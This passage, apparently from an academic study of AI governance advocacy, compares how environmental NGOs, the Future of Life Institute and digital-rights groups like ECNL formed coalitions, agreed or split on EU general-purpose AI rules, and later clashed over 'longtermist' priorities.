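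Environmental groups have faced similar choices about AI. Low (2026), in *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, interviewed nine people from such groups and found that they preferred pragmatic compromise to consensus. But in its reports, the movement also uses "justice" to connect digital rights, energy and climate, and commonly blames the concentration of power in large AI companies. These groups therefore share part of a diagnosis, which makes compromise easier for them than for FLI and the digital-rights groups, which had less common ground.

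The coalitions' actions partly support Stix and Maas. The October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI was close to what the two had proposed, but the objection proved correct afterwards, when the signatories had no joint position as negotiators chose which models to regulate most strictly. FLI's American allies agreed on both the danger and the remedy in September 2026, though the large civil-rights groups were not among them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's hope for research remains mostly unfulfilled, if 59 papers out of 3,536 are a fair measure.

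Signing together did not create much trust either. ECNL signed the October 2022 letter alongside FLI. Less than two years later, in a report for the European Fund, ECNL cautioned EU institutions, without naming FLI, about organisations with "longtermist views" that drew attention away from "existing, real-life harms". It also advised donors to consider this concern when making grants.
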